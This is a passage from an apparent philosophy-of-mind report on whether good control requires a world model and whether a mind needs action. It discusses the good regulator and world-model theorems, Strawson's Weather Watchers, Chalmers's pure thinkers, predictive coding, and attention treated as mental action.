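Low entropy is also a poor measure of success for an animal. A regulator that kept Z at 1 would score as well as one that kept it at 0, even if 0 stood for a healthy body temperature and 1 for a fatal one. To apply the theorem to survival, one has to specify which outcomes the animal needs, as Bruineberg and colleagues had to do for surprise.

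The paper does give a good reason for a regulator to anticipate. A centre in a cow's brain increases heat production, but only once the blood has cooled. Normally, nerves in the skin detect cold air first, and the cow produces more heat before its blood temperature drops. Conant and Ashby argue that a regulator can in principle remove all variation in the outcome if it responds to the causes of errors, but not if it waits for the errors themselves. They thought evolution had moved the higher animals towards the more anticipatory kind of regulation. This argument that prediction improves control is easier to believe than the claim in the theorem's title.

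### When control does require a model

Wentworth repaired the theorem by adding a memory and a delay. In his version, the regulator receives some data about S and must select what to keep before it receives its task. It then chooses its response based on its memory and the description of the task. Success now means high expected utility instead of low entropy.

Suppose a woman hears the weather forecast in the morning. If the only decision ahead of her is whether to take an umbrella, she can remember "take it" and forget the rest. But if her colleagues might offer her bets on rain at any odds, she has to remember the probability of rain, because for any two different probabilities there are odds at which she should accept the bet given one and refuse it given the other.

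The general proof works in the same way. If two sets of data support the same beliefs about S, they require the same response in every task, so a memory that stores only what the tasks require will not distinguish them. If they support different beliefs, and the possible tasks are varied enough, at least one task will require different responses, so the memory has to distinguish them. Limited memory and varied tasks together therefore produce a model whose states correspond one to one with the possible posterior beliefs about S. This is much closer to what predictive processing attributes to the brain than a mapping from S to R is.

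Control engineers have a more concrete result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) describes its classical form. To cancel a certain class of disturbance perfectly, and to keep doing so when the equipment it controls changes slightly, a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. For example, a sluice gate might keep the water in a dock exactly level as the tide rises and falls. Once the level is perfect, there is no error to react to, yet the gate has to keep moving, so something in its controller must oscillate at the rhythm of the tide.

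*The Internal Model Principle*, an explanation of Wonham's more abstract version, states the assumptions clearly. As long as the whole system stays in a desired state, each state of the controller must be determined only by the controller's previous state. The controller's sequence of states must also be enough, in principle, to identify the state in which the whole system started. It follows that each state in which the controller keeps the system corresponds to a different state of the controller, and that the two change in step. This result depends on perfect regulation, which no animal achieves, and the classical version applies only to linear systems.

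Ruffini's theorem assumes neither linearity nor perfect regulation. It measures regulation by how far the outcomes can be compressed, using K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A regulator is good if the record of outcomes is more compressible with the regulator on than with it off, and Δ is the difference in bits. Ruffini says a regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator shortens the description of the world. The number of bits saved, M, is the information the two share. Under a prior that favours short programs, the probability of any particular pairing of world and regulator, given the outcomes, is at most a constant times 2^(M−Δ). This bound halves with every bit by which M falls short of Δ.

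This makes a model likely but not necessary. A switch that turns off a noisy radio produces a large Δ, because silence is very compressible, but the switch contains hardly any information about the broadcast. Ruffini's theorem implies that such a pairing is improbable under the prior, but does not exclude it. The definition of a model is also easy to meet. In Ruffini's view, an ordinary on/off thermostat has a model because its rule reflects that heating warms a room and that outdoor conditions change slowly. The same thermostat fails the internal model principle because it lets the temperature drift up and down around its setting.

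### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that perform tasks without any apparent internal model. Virgo and colleagues accept these cases, but they prove that every good regulator has a model in a different sense, because an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently with what it senses.

Suppose, for example, that a thermostat turns a heater on at 20°C and off at 24°C. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. If the heater starts on with the room at 19–23°C, or off with the room at 21–25°C, the temperature will stay between 19°C and 25°C indefinitely. An observer can therefore treat "on" as the belief that the room is at 19–23°C and "off" as the belief that it is at 21–25°C. Both beliefs imply that the temperature is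 acceptable. Each time the thermostat switches, the observer attributes a new belief to it, and the new belief is always true.

The general proof has the same structure. To count as a good regulator, an agent must have some set of starting conditions from which it and its environment always stay in good states and never leave the set. For each state of the agent, the observer attributes the belief that the environment is in one of the conditions that the set pairs with that state. Because the agent and environment never leave the set, these beliefs stay true as the agent acts and receives new sensations. Conversely, if an observer can attribute beliefs of this kind, according to which the goal is always met, the agent is a good regulator. The theorem also applies to an organism that regulates its own temperature, and even then the model is of the organism's surroundings.

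But the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, and it achieves its "goal" by staying where it is. The theorem lets an observer attribute to the doorstop one unchanging belief, that the door is in a condition in which it will stay open. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, and whose beliefs change with every clue. They think many systems of interest lie between the two. On their account, the observer decides what to treat as the agent, what its goal is and how it achieves the goal, so the model depends partly on the observer. But the patterns in behaviour that make an interpretation possible are real, so the observer's choice isn't arbitrary.

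If a doorstop can have a model, having one is not much evidence of a mind. Whether something has a mind depends on what distinguishes the detective from the doorstop, and Virgo and colleagues do not yet have a measure of that difference.

### What capable agents must have learned

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a stricter definition of a model, and their agents need not be optimal. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply the term "world model" to everything from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an approximation of P(s′|s,a), the probability that the environment will move to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. The agent receives goals made up of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. For every goal with up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance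 of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with a probability of 0.3, but only the agent has learned this. An experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can press the button 100 times and have the door open at most r times, or press it 100 times and have the door open more than r times. Its first move commits it to one of the two. When r is small, a competent agent bets on more than r openings, and when r is large it bets on at most r. It changes over when r is about 30, so the experimenter can estimate the probability without ever looking inside the agent or pressing the button. In general, the error of the estimate P̂ is bounded by

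|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

If P is 0.3 and the agent does at least 90% as well as possible on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, the estimate is within 0.07 of the truth. With 1,001 sub-goals, it is within about 0.02. Richens and colleagues also tested the method in randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered a good model on average, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

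An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need such a model. If one button usually opens the door and another rarely does, the agent only needs to know which is better, and its choices reveal almost nothing about the probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract even a rough model from the behaviour of such an agent. So the theorem applies to agents that plan over many steps, which many regulators never do.

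The proof also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its laws don't change, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the agent always sees which state it is in. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops the last assumption and allows the agent to choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. The goals in this version concern the real state of the environment, which may be hidden, so, oddly, an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that restating the goals in terms of observations would avoid this, but then an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world, for instance if every state looked the same. This makes it harder to use the theorem to support active inference, since accounts like Kenny's express an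 organism's requirements as a distribution over its own sensations.

An earlier theorem, from Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), concerns changes in the environment instead of changes of goal. It applies to an agent that must make good decisions after a wide range of changes to the process that generates its data. The paper treats each change as an intervention, which sets or transforms a variable from outside. In almost every environment, the way an optimal agent's decisions change across these interventions is enough to reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that affect success. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall. A later section covers what a learner could discover about causes without such interventions.

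For simplicity, Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision has no effect on the environment. For example, a radiologist who labels a shadow on a scan as a tumour does not change the tumour by labelling it. Their theorem therefore covers ordinary prediction and classification, but not tasks in which an agent succeeds by changing the world.

### From control to models, and not back

All these theorems show that good performance requires a model, in one sense or another. None of them shows that having a model is enough to make a system control something. Virgo and colleagues also prove a converse of their theorem, but it assumes both beliefs and a goal that, according to those beliefs, is always met. In the modulo-3 example, a system could track every value of S perfectly and still always respond with 0, which would leave H(Z) at 1.585 bits. The fixed-camera system may likewise model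 the street without controlling anything in it. So the theorems support the claim that brains contain models, which both sides of this dispute accept, but they do not establish whether a system with a model has to act.

Richens and colleagues note that an agent could learn an accurate world model and still perform badly, for example because of planning errors, and that their method might then underestimate what the agent has learned. They also mention proposals to make AI safer by building passive oracles, which would be world models without agents attached. Their theorem does not imply that such oracles are impossible.

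Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is sufficient for working out good decisions. But this only means that the decisions could be derived from the model. A system could have the model and never derive them.

Some of the theorems don't require control in the ordinary sense. The woman who has to remember the probability of rain can't affect the weather by betting on it, and the radiologist's label doesn't change the tumour. A defender of active inference could reply that betting and labelling are forms of control, but then predicting the next frame of a video presumably is too, and the fixed-camera system has control after all. If control instead means changing the environment, the results of Wentworth and of Richens and Everitt show that a sufficiently varied set of questions can make a model necessary without it. Predicting a single camera feed may not meet their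 conditions, but that would be because the task isn't varied enough, not because the system can't act.

The 2025 theorem is different because it is about agents that change their environment, and its world models include actions as inputs. The fixed-camera system has no such model, since it has no actions whose results it could predict. In their experiments, though, Richens and colleagues trained the agents on recordings of random movement, so the agents had to learn from data about actions but did not have to be pursuing goals when the data was produced.

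### What a premise about purpose would have to add

Someone might object that the library exists only because people make voyages. Perhaps any model, even one not currently in use, similarly depends on control for its existence or its meaning. The phrase "for the sake of" expresses this idea, which needs a premise about purpose that no theorem provides.

The most promising candidate is an evolutionary explanation, on which brains contain models because ancestors with better models were better at keeping themselves alive. Richens and colleagues offer some support. If an animal has to succeed at a simple navigation task the first time, because failure might kill it, then it needs a world model. They suggest that this could explain how abilities such as imagining alternatives arose, without appealing to special conditions like uncertain food supplies or a complicated social life. The explanation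 is plausible, but natural selection requires only that regulators be good enough, and the model-free agents of artificial life show how much a simple mechanism can do in a suitable environment.

Even if the models in brains exist for the sake of control, not every model does. The video network described at the start was trained by keeping the adjustments that reduced its prediction errors, and no organism's survival depended on the result. On one well-known account in the philosophy of biology, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there, as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. On this account, the network's model also has a function, which is to predict. A defender of the argument would have to add that only a history of control can make something a genuine model, or make its owner a mind. But that is close to the constitutive claim that the argument was supposed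 to establish.

A more defensible claim is that purpose sets the standard for judging a thing. A heart that pumps badly is still a heart, but we can call it defective because hearts are for pumping. Conant and Ashby make this comparison themselves, noting that hydraulic engineers understand pumping well enough to measure a heart's efficiency. They hoped that a theory of regulation would let us judge brains in the same way. But a predictor can be wrong without having originated in control. If the fixed-camera system assigns a high probability to a car in the next frame and no car appears, its prediction was poor, regardless of how or why the system was built. This is a problem for the argument that nothing is a model unless it can be wrong, and that the brain's model can be wrong because it originated in control.

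Something's original purpose does not always determine what it is now. Engineers built mechanical tide predictors so that ships could enter and leave harbour safely. One running in a museum still predicts the tide, though no captain consults it. Its original purpose explains why it has its particular wheels and pulleys, but an identical machine built by a hobbyist out of curiosity would predict the tide just as accurately.

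Virgo and colleagues are more sceptical about purposes generally. On their account, an observer brings the set of good states to the system. For a robot, the set might come from the designer's specification. For an organism, they describe it as a "fiction" that could stand in for what a biologist knows or supposes about its evolutionary history. If that is right, purpose is part of an interpretation and can't settle what a system is apart from any interpretation. They acknowledge that one could instead follow the enactivists and treat self-maintenance as more fundamental than any other goal, perhaps by defining the good states as those in which the system still exists. An organism would then have a purpose of its own, but that purpose would depend on what the organism does now to keep existing, so the argument would rest on bodily need rather than evolutionary history.

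A defender who does rely on ancestry could explain why a paralysed woman has a mind and the fixed-camera system lacks one, because she has a brain that evolved for control and the camera system does not. But the requirement then has little to do with her own actions. Someone who had never moved would also meet it, because she too would have descended from animals that moved.

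## The view that prediction is enough

The opposing view is that a mind needs a model of its world but doesn't need to be able to act on that world. Few people defend it in those words. The philosophers who imagined minds that never act were mostly not thinking about predictive processing, and the neuroscientists who built predictive models without action were explaining vision, so the case for the view has to draw on both. It also has to support two different claims, that action is not necessary for a mind and that prediction is sufficient for one. Nearly all the arguments are for the first claim.

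### The Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson, in *Mental Reality* (1994), imagined a species that has never acted. The Weather Watchers are rooted to the surface of their planet and take a deep interest in the local weather. They see clouds gather, expect rain and hope that it will hold off. They have no muscles, or anything that could do the same job, and no disposition to act. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, describes a paralysed person as an agent who still has dispositions and is frustrated partly because they don't lead to actions. A Weather Watcher can hope for sun without this kind of frustration, because it has no disposition to act that could be blocked.

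Strawson meant the story as a counterexample to what he calls neobehaviourism, the assumption that mental states are inseparable from dispositions to behave in publicly observable ways. If the story is coherent, there could be beings with beliefs and hopes but no such dispositions, so bodily action can't be part of what it is to have a mind.

Strawson also considers arguments that a creature must be able to act to have a concept of space, use a language or want anything. The worry about space applies to any passive predictor, because a being that has never walked round anything might experience only a succession of flat appearances. But a Weather Watcher could see a cloud pass behind a peak and come out on the other side, and the simplest explanation would be that the cloud was still somewhere while it was out of sight.

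Strawson stipulates that the Weather Watchers have experiences, and he thinks experience is what makes something a mental being. He describes a machine with a round hole and a square hole, through which circular and square shapes drop into separate boxes. In a sense the machine can tell circles from squares, as people can, but most of us wouldn't call the machine's ability mental. Strawson argues that there is sometimes no right answer about which abilities count as mental. He therefore draws the line at whether a being has experiences or is currently capable of them, as someone in dreamless sleep is. He presents this as an intuition, without arguing for it. If he is right, the fixed-camera system has a mind only if it has experiences, and better predictions would not guarantee that it did. So the Weather Watchers show at most that a mind can lack bodily action, not that prediction is sufficient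 for one.

Strawson's story of the Weather Watchers also allows for mental action. Milligan notes that Strawson is concerned with overt, public behaviour, not the kind of action involved in mental arithmetic. A Weather Watcher might shift her attention from one cloud to another, or try to remember how last week's storm began. Someone who thinks that a mind must act, but counts mental actions, can accept the whole story.

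### Hoping for sun without doing anything about it

The main objection is that Strawson's story is incoherent, because beliefs and desires are defined partly by what they dispose one to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) calls the action-based theory of desire the most widely held. On a common version, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Nora wants tea if she is disposed to put the kettle on, ask a friend for a cup, or do whatever else she thinks will get her some. Similarly, believing it will rain might partly consist in being disposed to take an umbrella if one wants to stay dry. If these definitions are right, a Weather Watcher who hopes for sun is impossible by definition, like a married bachelor.

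One reply is that people want many things without being disposed to do anything about them. Someone can want never to have been born, or want a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does. In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley describes a mother who wants her child to apologise unprompted, so part of what she wants is not to intervene. Milligan imagines a man whose friend has written a paper arguing that a strange substance on a distant planet is water. The man wants his friend to be right, so once he understands the paper he wants the substance to be water, though he has no interest in the planet or plans concerning it.

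These examples count against the theory that every desire is a disposition to act. They don't show that the Weather Watchers could have desires, though, because the mother and the friend act on most of their other desires. Similarly, some banknotes can be forgeries, but it doesn't follow that all of them could be. Perhaps an idle wish counts as a desire only because it belongs to someone who also has ordinary desires that they act on.

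A defender of the action-based theory can also say that the Weather Watchers are disposed to act, since one who wants sun *would* do something about it if she had the means and knew how to use them. Strawson's answer, as Milligan reports it, is that the conditions that trigger a disposition can't include turning the thing into an agent, or almost anything would be disposed to do almost anything. Milligan is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*. A pile of the chemicals that make up his body would applaud too if someone first organised it into a copy of him, but nobody would say the pile is disposed to applaud.

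This seems right about the pile of chemicals. It is less clear that it applies to the Weather Watchers, who can already think and perhaps direct their attention. If they can direct their attention, they may already be agents without muscles, in which case gaining muscles would not make them agents. Strawson's reply is therefore safest if the Weather Watchers perform no mental actions either. But that makes the story harder to accept, because thoughts would simply occur to them and they would never try to work anything out.

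Strawson thinks that feeling, rather than a disposition to act, makes something a desire. On his view, a Weather Watcher wants sun because sun would please her and rain would displease her. Roughley agrees that desire doesn't require a disposition to act, but questions whether it requires feeling either. He imagines "Disaffected Weather Watchers", who have also lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure. They still set standards for the weather and note when it meets them, but they don't enjoy it. For Roughley, wanting something is having an attitude that one could express by saying "Let it be the case that...". A cleaner who wants to empty an office bin need not expect any pleasure from it. Roughley complains that Strawson has only a "sense" that beings without feelings would not have desires.

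On another theory, desires are states whose *function* is to produce action, so a paralysed woman has them, but a Weather Watcher may not unless its ancestors moved. On the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. A creature that by its nature could neither move nor feel could then have desires, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes is likely to seem outlandish.

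The objection has less force against belief. A Weather Watcher who believes that rain is coming will be surprised if the sky clears, and will infer that the ground is about to get wet. Philosophers who define mental states by their typical causes and effects can count these effects as well as behaviour. Roughley thinks they should, and that focusing only on action is inadequate even by their own standards. If that is right, the dispositional objection may show that a being with no tendency to act would *want* nothing, but it could still believe a great deal. That fits the fixed-camera system fairly well, since its model is only a forecast and contains nothing like Roughley's "Let it be the case".

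### Pure thinkers

Chalmers also removes the senses. His "pure thinkers" can think, but have never been able to sense anything and have no mental imagery. He traces the idea to the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who described a man created fully formed and floating in space, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought this man would still affirm that he existed. Chalmers points out that the floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he could see if someone uncovered his eyes. Pure thinkers lack bodily senses too, and Chalmers says his arguments work just as well against the claim that thought needs sensorimotor capacities.

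Chalmers's argument starts with a system that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Such a system seems conceivable, and his principle is that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless something defeats either the appearance of conceivability or the step from conceivability to possibility. He looks for a defeater and doesn't find one.

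The most important possibility is that thinking has a hidden essence. People could once conceive of water that wasn't H₂O, but since water turned out to be H₂O, they were conceiving of some other liquid that looked like it. Thinking may likewise turn out to be a process that involves sensing or moving. The imagined system would then be doing something else, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He replies that if schminking met every requirement in our concept of thinking, it would be thinking, or at least something just as good.

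The other defeaters he considers are theories on which all thought consists partly in something outside pure thought, such as sensory representation, relations to the environment, or motor action. He replies to each that there is good evidence that *some* thought depends on these things, but little evidence that all thought does. The concept of red may depend on seeing red, but it is much less plausible that the concept of two depends on seeing anything. He allows, however, that arithmetical thought may have to involve *mental* action, and rejects only the claim that it requires the capacity for bodily action.

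A pure thinker could think that it exists, that something causes its thoughts, or that there are quantities related by certain laws. It couldn't fully grasp redness or pain, and probably not walking or dancing either. It might have a mathematical conception of space, but not the conception we get from seeing things laid out around us. Chalmers calls this a largely structuralist thinker, meaning that it could understand how the parts of the world are related but not much about what they are like.

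The pure thinker is difficult to use in support of the view that prediction is enough. It receives no sensory input, so it has none to predict. If a pure thinker is possible, a mind can do without action, but it can also do without the activity that predictive processing takes to be the basis of all mental life. Chalmers suggests that a pure thinker able to introspect might develop a small science of its own patterns of thought, and one could stretch the theory to cover predictions of that kind. Otherwise, someone who relies on pure thinkers has to restrict predictive processing to some minds, presumably including human ones. The example is then of little use for understanding those minds, since Chalmers thinks it very likely that a human born without any senses would never develop the ability to think.

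Chalmers also describes a being closer to a language model, a "pure thinker/talker", which understands and produces language but has no other senses. It could come to think about Barack Obama by receiving enough sentences about him, because the use of his name goes back, through other speakers, to the man himself. Most people acquired the concept this way too. The example is more useful here than the pure thinker because the being has a stream of input to predict and can learn about the world from it. Talking is a way of acting, but the being's grasp of the name seems to depend on the sentences it receives, not those it produces. Chalmers does not claim that any language model is such a being.

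### How much imagined beings can establish

Intuitions about imaginary cases are reasonable evidence against the unrestricted constitutive claim. That claim covers every possible mind, so a single coherent exception would refute it, even if no such mind exists. But these intuitions have no bearing on whether human infants need to act to develop minds.

Someone who tries to imagine the life of a Weather Watcher probably pictures herself standing still and looking up. But her sense of distance comes from walking, and her idea of rain includes running for shelter. She is imagining someone who has stopped moving, which may be no guide to a being that has never moved. This objection is harder to apply to the arithmetical thinker, because judging that one plus one is two doesn't seem to require a limb, or even the memory of one. But proving that there are infinitely many primes takes several steps,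 and a thinker has to choose which to take next. The arithmetical thinker therefore offers the strongest case that a mind can do without bodily action, but the weakest case that it can do without mental action.

The method also has no obvious stopping point. Strawson removes the disposition to act, Roughley removes pleasure, and Chalmers removes the senses, and each finds that a mind, or at least a desire, is left. Another philosopher may find that it disappeared at the first step, and it's hard to say what mistake either has made. Chalmers says that his quick arguments are far from conclusive. They do give anyone who claims that all thought consists partly in bodily action the burden of supporting that claim with more than cases in which thought and action happen to occur together. They don't establish that the fixed-camera system thinks, because Strawson and Chalmers both *stipulate* that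 their beings have minds and then ask what the beings could do without, but it is disputed whether the camera system has a mind.

### Predictive coding before active inference

A different kind of support comes from the history of predictive processing, which began with models that had no place for action. The best known is the model of the visual cortex that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999. It consists of a hierarchy of levels, each of which predicts the activity of the level below and receives back only the error in its prediction. With a single input and a single hidden cause, and without some terms that keep the values small, the network minimises

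E = (I − Ur)² / σ² + (r − r_td)² / σ_td²

Here I is the input, r is the network's estimate of the cause, and U is a learned weight that turns the estimate into a prediction, Ur. r_td is the prediction of r from the level above. Dividing each error by its variance, σ² or σ_td², weights it by its precision.

Suppose that I is 10, U is 2, both variances are 1, and r_td, the prediction from the level above, is 4. The input alone would give an r of 5, since 2 × 5 is 10. The total error is 4 when r is 4 and 1 when r is 5. It is lowest, at 0.8, when r is 4.8. The network performs perceptual inference by adjusting r to minimize this error, and it learns by adjusting U more slowly over many images. No term in the formula represents movement, and the network can't change I.

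Rao and Ballard trained the network on small patches of photographs of natural scenes. Its units came to respond to edges and bars, as cells in the visual cortex do. Some also reproduced a puzzling effect in which a cell responds strongly to a short bar but more weakly when the bar extends beyond the region the cell responds to. In the model, these units signal prediction error. Lines in natural scenes usually continue, so the level above predicts a long bar well and the error is small, whereas a short bar violates the prediction.

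The theory therefore allows inferring causes from input, and learning how to do so, to be separated from acting on the results. This is good evidence that "predictive processing" doesn't mean "active inference", though some later definitions say otherwise. But a model of part of the visual cortex was never meant to be a model of a whole mind. A textbook can cover digestion separately from breathing, even though an animal needs both. Rao himself now leads the group that wants to add policy networks to language models.

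### Keeping prediction and replacing the mechanism

In *Action Prevents Error* (2017), Vance accepts that minds minimise prediction error in everything they do, but rejects the standard account of bodily movement, in which spinal reflexes cancel prediction errors.

One of Vance's objections is that the same pathways would have to do two incompatible jobs. While someone reaches for a cup, the pathways must predict where her arm is supposed to be, to keep it moving, and also estimate where it actually is, so that she can correct the reach. Defenders of the account say that the brain switches between moving and updating by adjusting precision. Vance replies that the brain would have to switch many times during a single reach, and that it isn't clear how it would keep track of the intended path in the meantime.

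The other objections concern people who have lost the nerve signals that report the state of their muscles. They can still move the affected limbs but cannot feel where those limbs are. Vance argues that if the same predictions produce both movement and that feeling, patients who move should feel something, at least when vision supplies some of the missing feedback.

The accuracy of patients without muscle feedback is also hard to explain. Suppose the descending prediction has a value of 10 and the muscle's feedback has a value of 4, so the motor neuron responds to the difference of 6. Without feedback, it would respond to the full 10, and the movement should go wrong. These patients' movements often do go wrong, but one patient who reached for remembered targets with his eyes closed was as accurate as healthy people when he moved fast, though much worse at slow and natural speeds. Vance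 takes this as evidence for ordinary motor commands, because they don't need to be compared with feedback at the start of a movement, and feedback has little time to contribute when the movement is fast.

Perhaps the patients' brains have learned to send different predictions that allow for the missing signal. Vance answers with the case of a man who could draw figures of eight in the air but not grasp a pen, and who could drive his old car at night but couldn't learn to drive a new one. A brain flexible enough to rework all its predictions should have managed the new car. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a handful of unusual patients. Vance also relies on the lack of any known period of relearning after the nerve damage, which may only mean that nobody looked for one.

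In Vance's alternative, the brain sends motor commands along their own pathway and uses an efference copy of each command to predict what the movement will feel like. The prediction comes true if the arm moves as commanded. There would have been an error if the arm had stayed still, so the action prevents an error instead of cancelling an existing one. This makes predictive processing compatible with optimal control theory, the more usual account of movement.

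If Vance is right, someone can accept predictive processing without believing that predictions move muscles, but it doesn't follow that a mind could do without action. Vance's subtitle, *Predictive Processing without Active Inference*, is easy to misread because Vance uses "active inference" to mean Friston's particular theory of motor control. In the sense used in this report, the people Vance describes perform active inference all day. Vance even explains play and exploration as ways of preventing error in the long run. The paper also sets mental action aside, so it doesn't support the idea of a mind with no action of any kind.

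### Allies and apparent allies

Neurorepresentationalism, a theory of consciousness developed by the neuroscientist Cyriel Pennartz, is closer to the view that prediction is enough. It holds that to be conscious is to have a rich representation of one's body and surroundings, which the brain constructs by prediction from several senses at once. Pennartz thinks this representation is for planning and pursuing goals. But he doesn't make policy-guided action a requirement for having it, so someone could be conscious of a room without selecting any course of action in it. His view differs from the view that conscious content changes only through active inference, which the next section discusses.

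*Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025) compares neurorepresentationalism with active inference and a third theory. Pennartz and Friston are both co-authors. The paper sets out hypotheses for experiments meant to test the theories against one another, and it distinguishes predictions about a theory's core from predictions about its auxiliary parts. For instance, a failed prediction about how active inference works in vision might not count against the claim that minds must act. Even if the results clearly favoured Pennartz's theory, they would support a conclusion about consciousness in brains like ours, and would not show that every good predictor is conscious.

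The philosopher Jakob Hohwy's internalist reading of predictive processing, which he defends most fully in *The Predictive Mind* (2013), doesn't support the view that prediction is enough, although it can seem to. On this reading, the brain has only its sensory input to go on and must infer everything beyond it, so the mind has no direct access to the world. A mind in that position can still act, just as the crew of a submerged submarine can steer while knowing the sea only through their instruments. Someone who rejects internalism, meanwhile, could hold that a Weather Watcher is in direct contact with the clouds even though she can't do anything to them.

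Hohwy argues that active inference is necessary because revising beliefs does not reduce surprise. In a passage that Vance quotes, he worries that a system that predicts the feeling of a moving arm could always correct the prediction instead of moving, and concludes that "a mechanism is thus needed to ensure agency". If he thought a mind could manage without acting, he would have no reason to require this mechanism.

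## The view that attention is already a form of action

Hohwy proposes that this mechanism is attention, since the brain has to attend away from evidence that the body is still before a movement can begin. In a 2015 reply to Ransom and Fazelpour's *Three Problems for the Predictive Coding Theory of Attention*, he calls action an attentional phenomenon. Other researchers, including Friston, make the converse claim that attention is a form of action.

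This view combines Friston's requirement that a mind act with Strawson's claim that a mind need not move. Whether the compromise works depends on what makes a change of attention something the mind does rather than something that happens to it.

### How a weight changes a percept

Suppose a system estimates how many degrees to the right of centre a sound is coming from. Before the sound arrives, its best guess is 0, with a precision of 1. The signal from the ears then indicates 10. If the uncertainty in both is Gaussian (bell-shaped), Bayes' rule makes the new estimate an average weighted by precision:

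posterior mean = (prior precision × prior mean + signal precision × signal) / (prior precision + signal precision)

If the signal also has a precision of 1, the estimate is (0 + 10)/2 = 5. If its precision is 4, the estimate is (0 + 40)/5 = 8. The signal from the ears is the same in both cases, but the system hears the sound in a different place. It is also more confident in the second case, because the precision of the new estimate is the sum of the two precisions, which is 5 instead of 2.

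Equivalently, the estimate moves from the prior by a fraction of the prediction error. The error here is 10, and the fraction, or gain, is the signal's share of the total precision, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. *Uncertainty, epistemics and active inference* compares this to the Kalman gain, which engineers use to combine a forecast with a noisy measurement. If the signal's precision were zero, the estimate would stay at 0, whatever the auditory signal. Because the shares add up to one, giving more weight to one source means giving less to the others.

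The same calculation may partly explain ventriloquism. Vision usually locates things more precisely than hearing does, so seeing the puppet's mouth move makes the voice seem to come from nearer the puppet.

Feldman and Friston (2010) proposed in *Attention, Uncertainty, and Free-Energy* that attention is the process of inferring these precisions. They simulated a task devised by the psychologist Michael Posner, in which a person looks at the centre of a screen while an arrow points to one side. A target usually appears on that side, and people detect it faster there even if they keep their eyes still. On the predictive account, people have learned that the arrow makes signals from the side it points to more reliable. Their brains therefore raise the gain on errors from that side, so the target changes their beliefs sooner. The simulation reproduced this advantage, along with competition between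 stimuli and the capture of attention.

The arrow raises the gain on signals from one side, and fog lowers the gain on vision, because the brain has learned when each signal is reliable. Neither change requires a choice, so identifying attention with precision doesn't make attention an action.

### Choosing a weight

*A World Unto Itself* distinguishes two meanings of "attention" in active inference. The first is the weighting just described, which concerns how reliable the data are. The second is how much a given policy for sampling the world would reduce uncertainty, so it involves choice by definition. The middle view joins the two by treating a change in weighting as something a policy can select.

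Metzinger named the difficulty with treating attention as action in the subtitle of a 2017 essay, "predictive control without sensory sheets". Sensory sheets are surfaces such as the retina and the skin. In a commentary on the essay, *The Problem of Mental Action*, Pezzulo (2018) points out that mental actions do not directly modify the external environment. Someone who raises her arm can compare the feeling she predicted with the one she gets, but it is less obvious what she could compare when she turns her attention to the sound of rain outside.

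In *'Seeing the Dark'*, Limanowski and Friston (2018) argue that the brain predicts precision as well as content. When a higher level predicts the feeling of a raised arm, reflexes fulfil the prediction by raising the arm. When it predicts that the sound of the rain will be precise, lower levels increase the gain on errors in that sound. They regard these descending predictions of precision as mental action. They exclude adjustments that a lower level makes by itself, such as the eye's adaptation to a bright room, because no higher level has predicted the precision.

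Limanowski and Friston's account also has to avoid a regress. If directing attention requires a policy, and a person could also direct attention to that policy, she would need a second policy to do so, and then a third. They reply that every policy already includes expectations about precision, so no further policy is needed to set them. For example, moving her eyes from one word to the next commits a person to suppressing the blur that sweeps across the retina, so she can't also choose to watch it. They conclude that people can never attend introspectively to their beliefs about what they are doing.

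A system that chose its weights only to make its current input less surprising would choose badly. Suppose the system in the sound example models the signal as the true direction plus noise. With a signal precision of 4, a reading of 10 has a surprise of 41.0 nats. At a precision of 1, the surprise falls to 26.3 because the model now expects more noise. Surprise is lowest, at 3.7, when the precision is about 0.01, but the estimate then moves only from 0 to 0.1. The system would avoid surprise by ignoring unexpected sounds, much as an agent could avoid it by staying in a dark room.

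Active-inference models avoid this by scoring policies on expected free energy. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues, 2024) divides this score into three parts. A policy scores well if its expected outcomes are close to the ones the agent prefers, if it leads to observations that are unambiguous about the state of the world, and if it is likely to teach the agent something about how states produce observations. In the sound example, raising the signal's precision from 1 to 4 reduces the ambiguity by 0.693 nats, so a policy of listening harder scores better. But this is a real gain only if attending makes the signal more reliable. If attending only raises the system's estimate of the signal's reliability, the system will treat noise as information.

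### A model of noticing that one's mind has wandered

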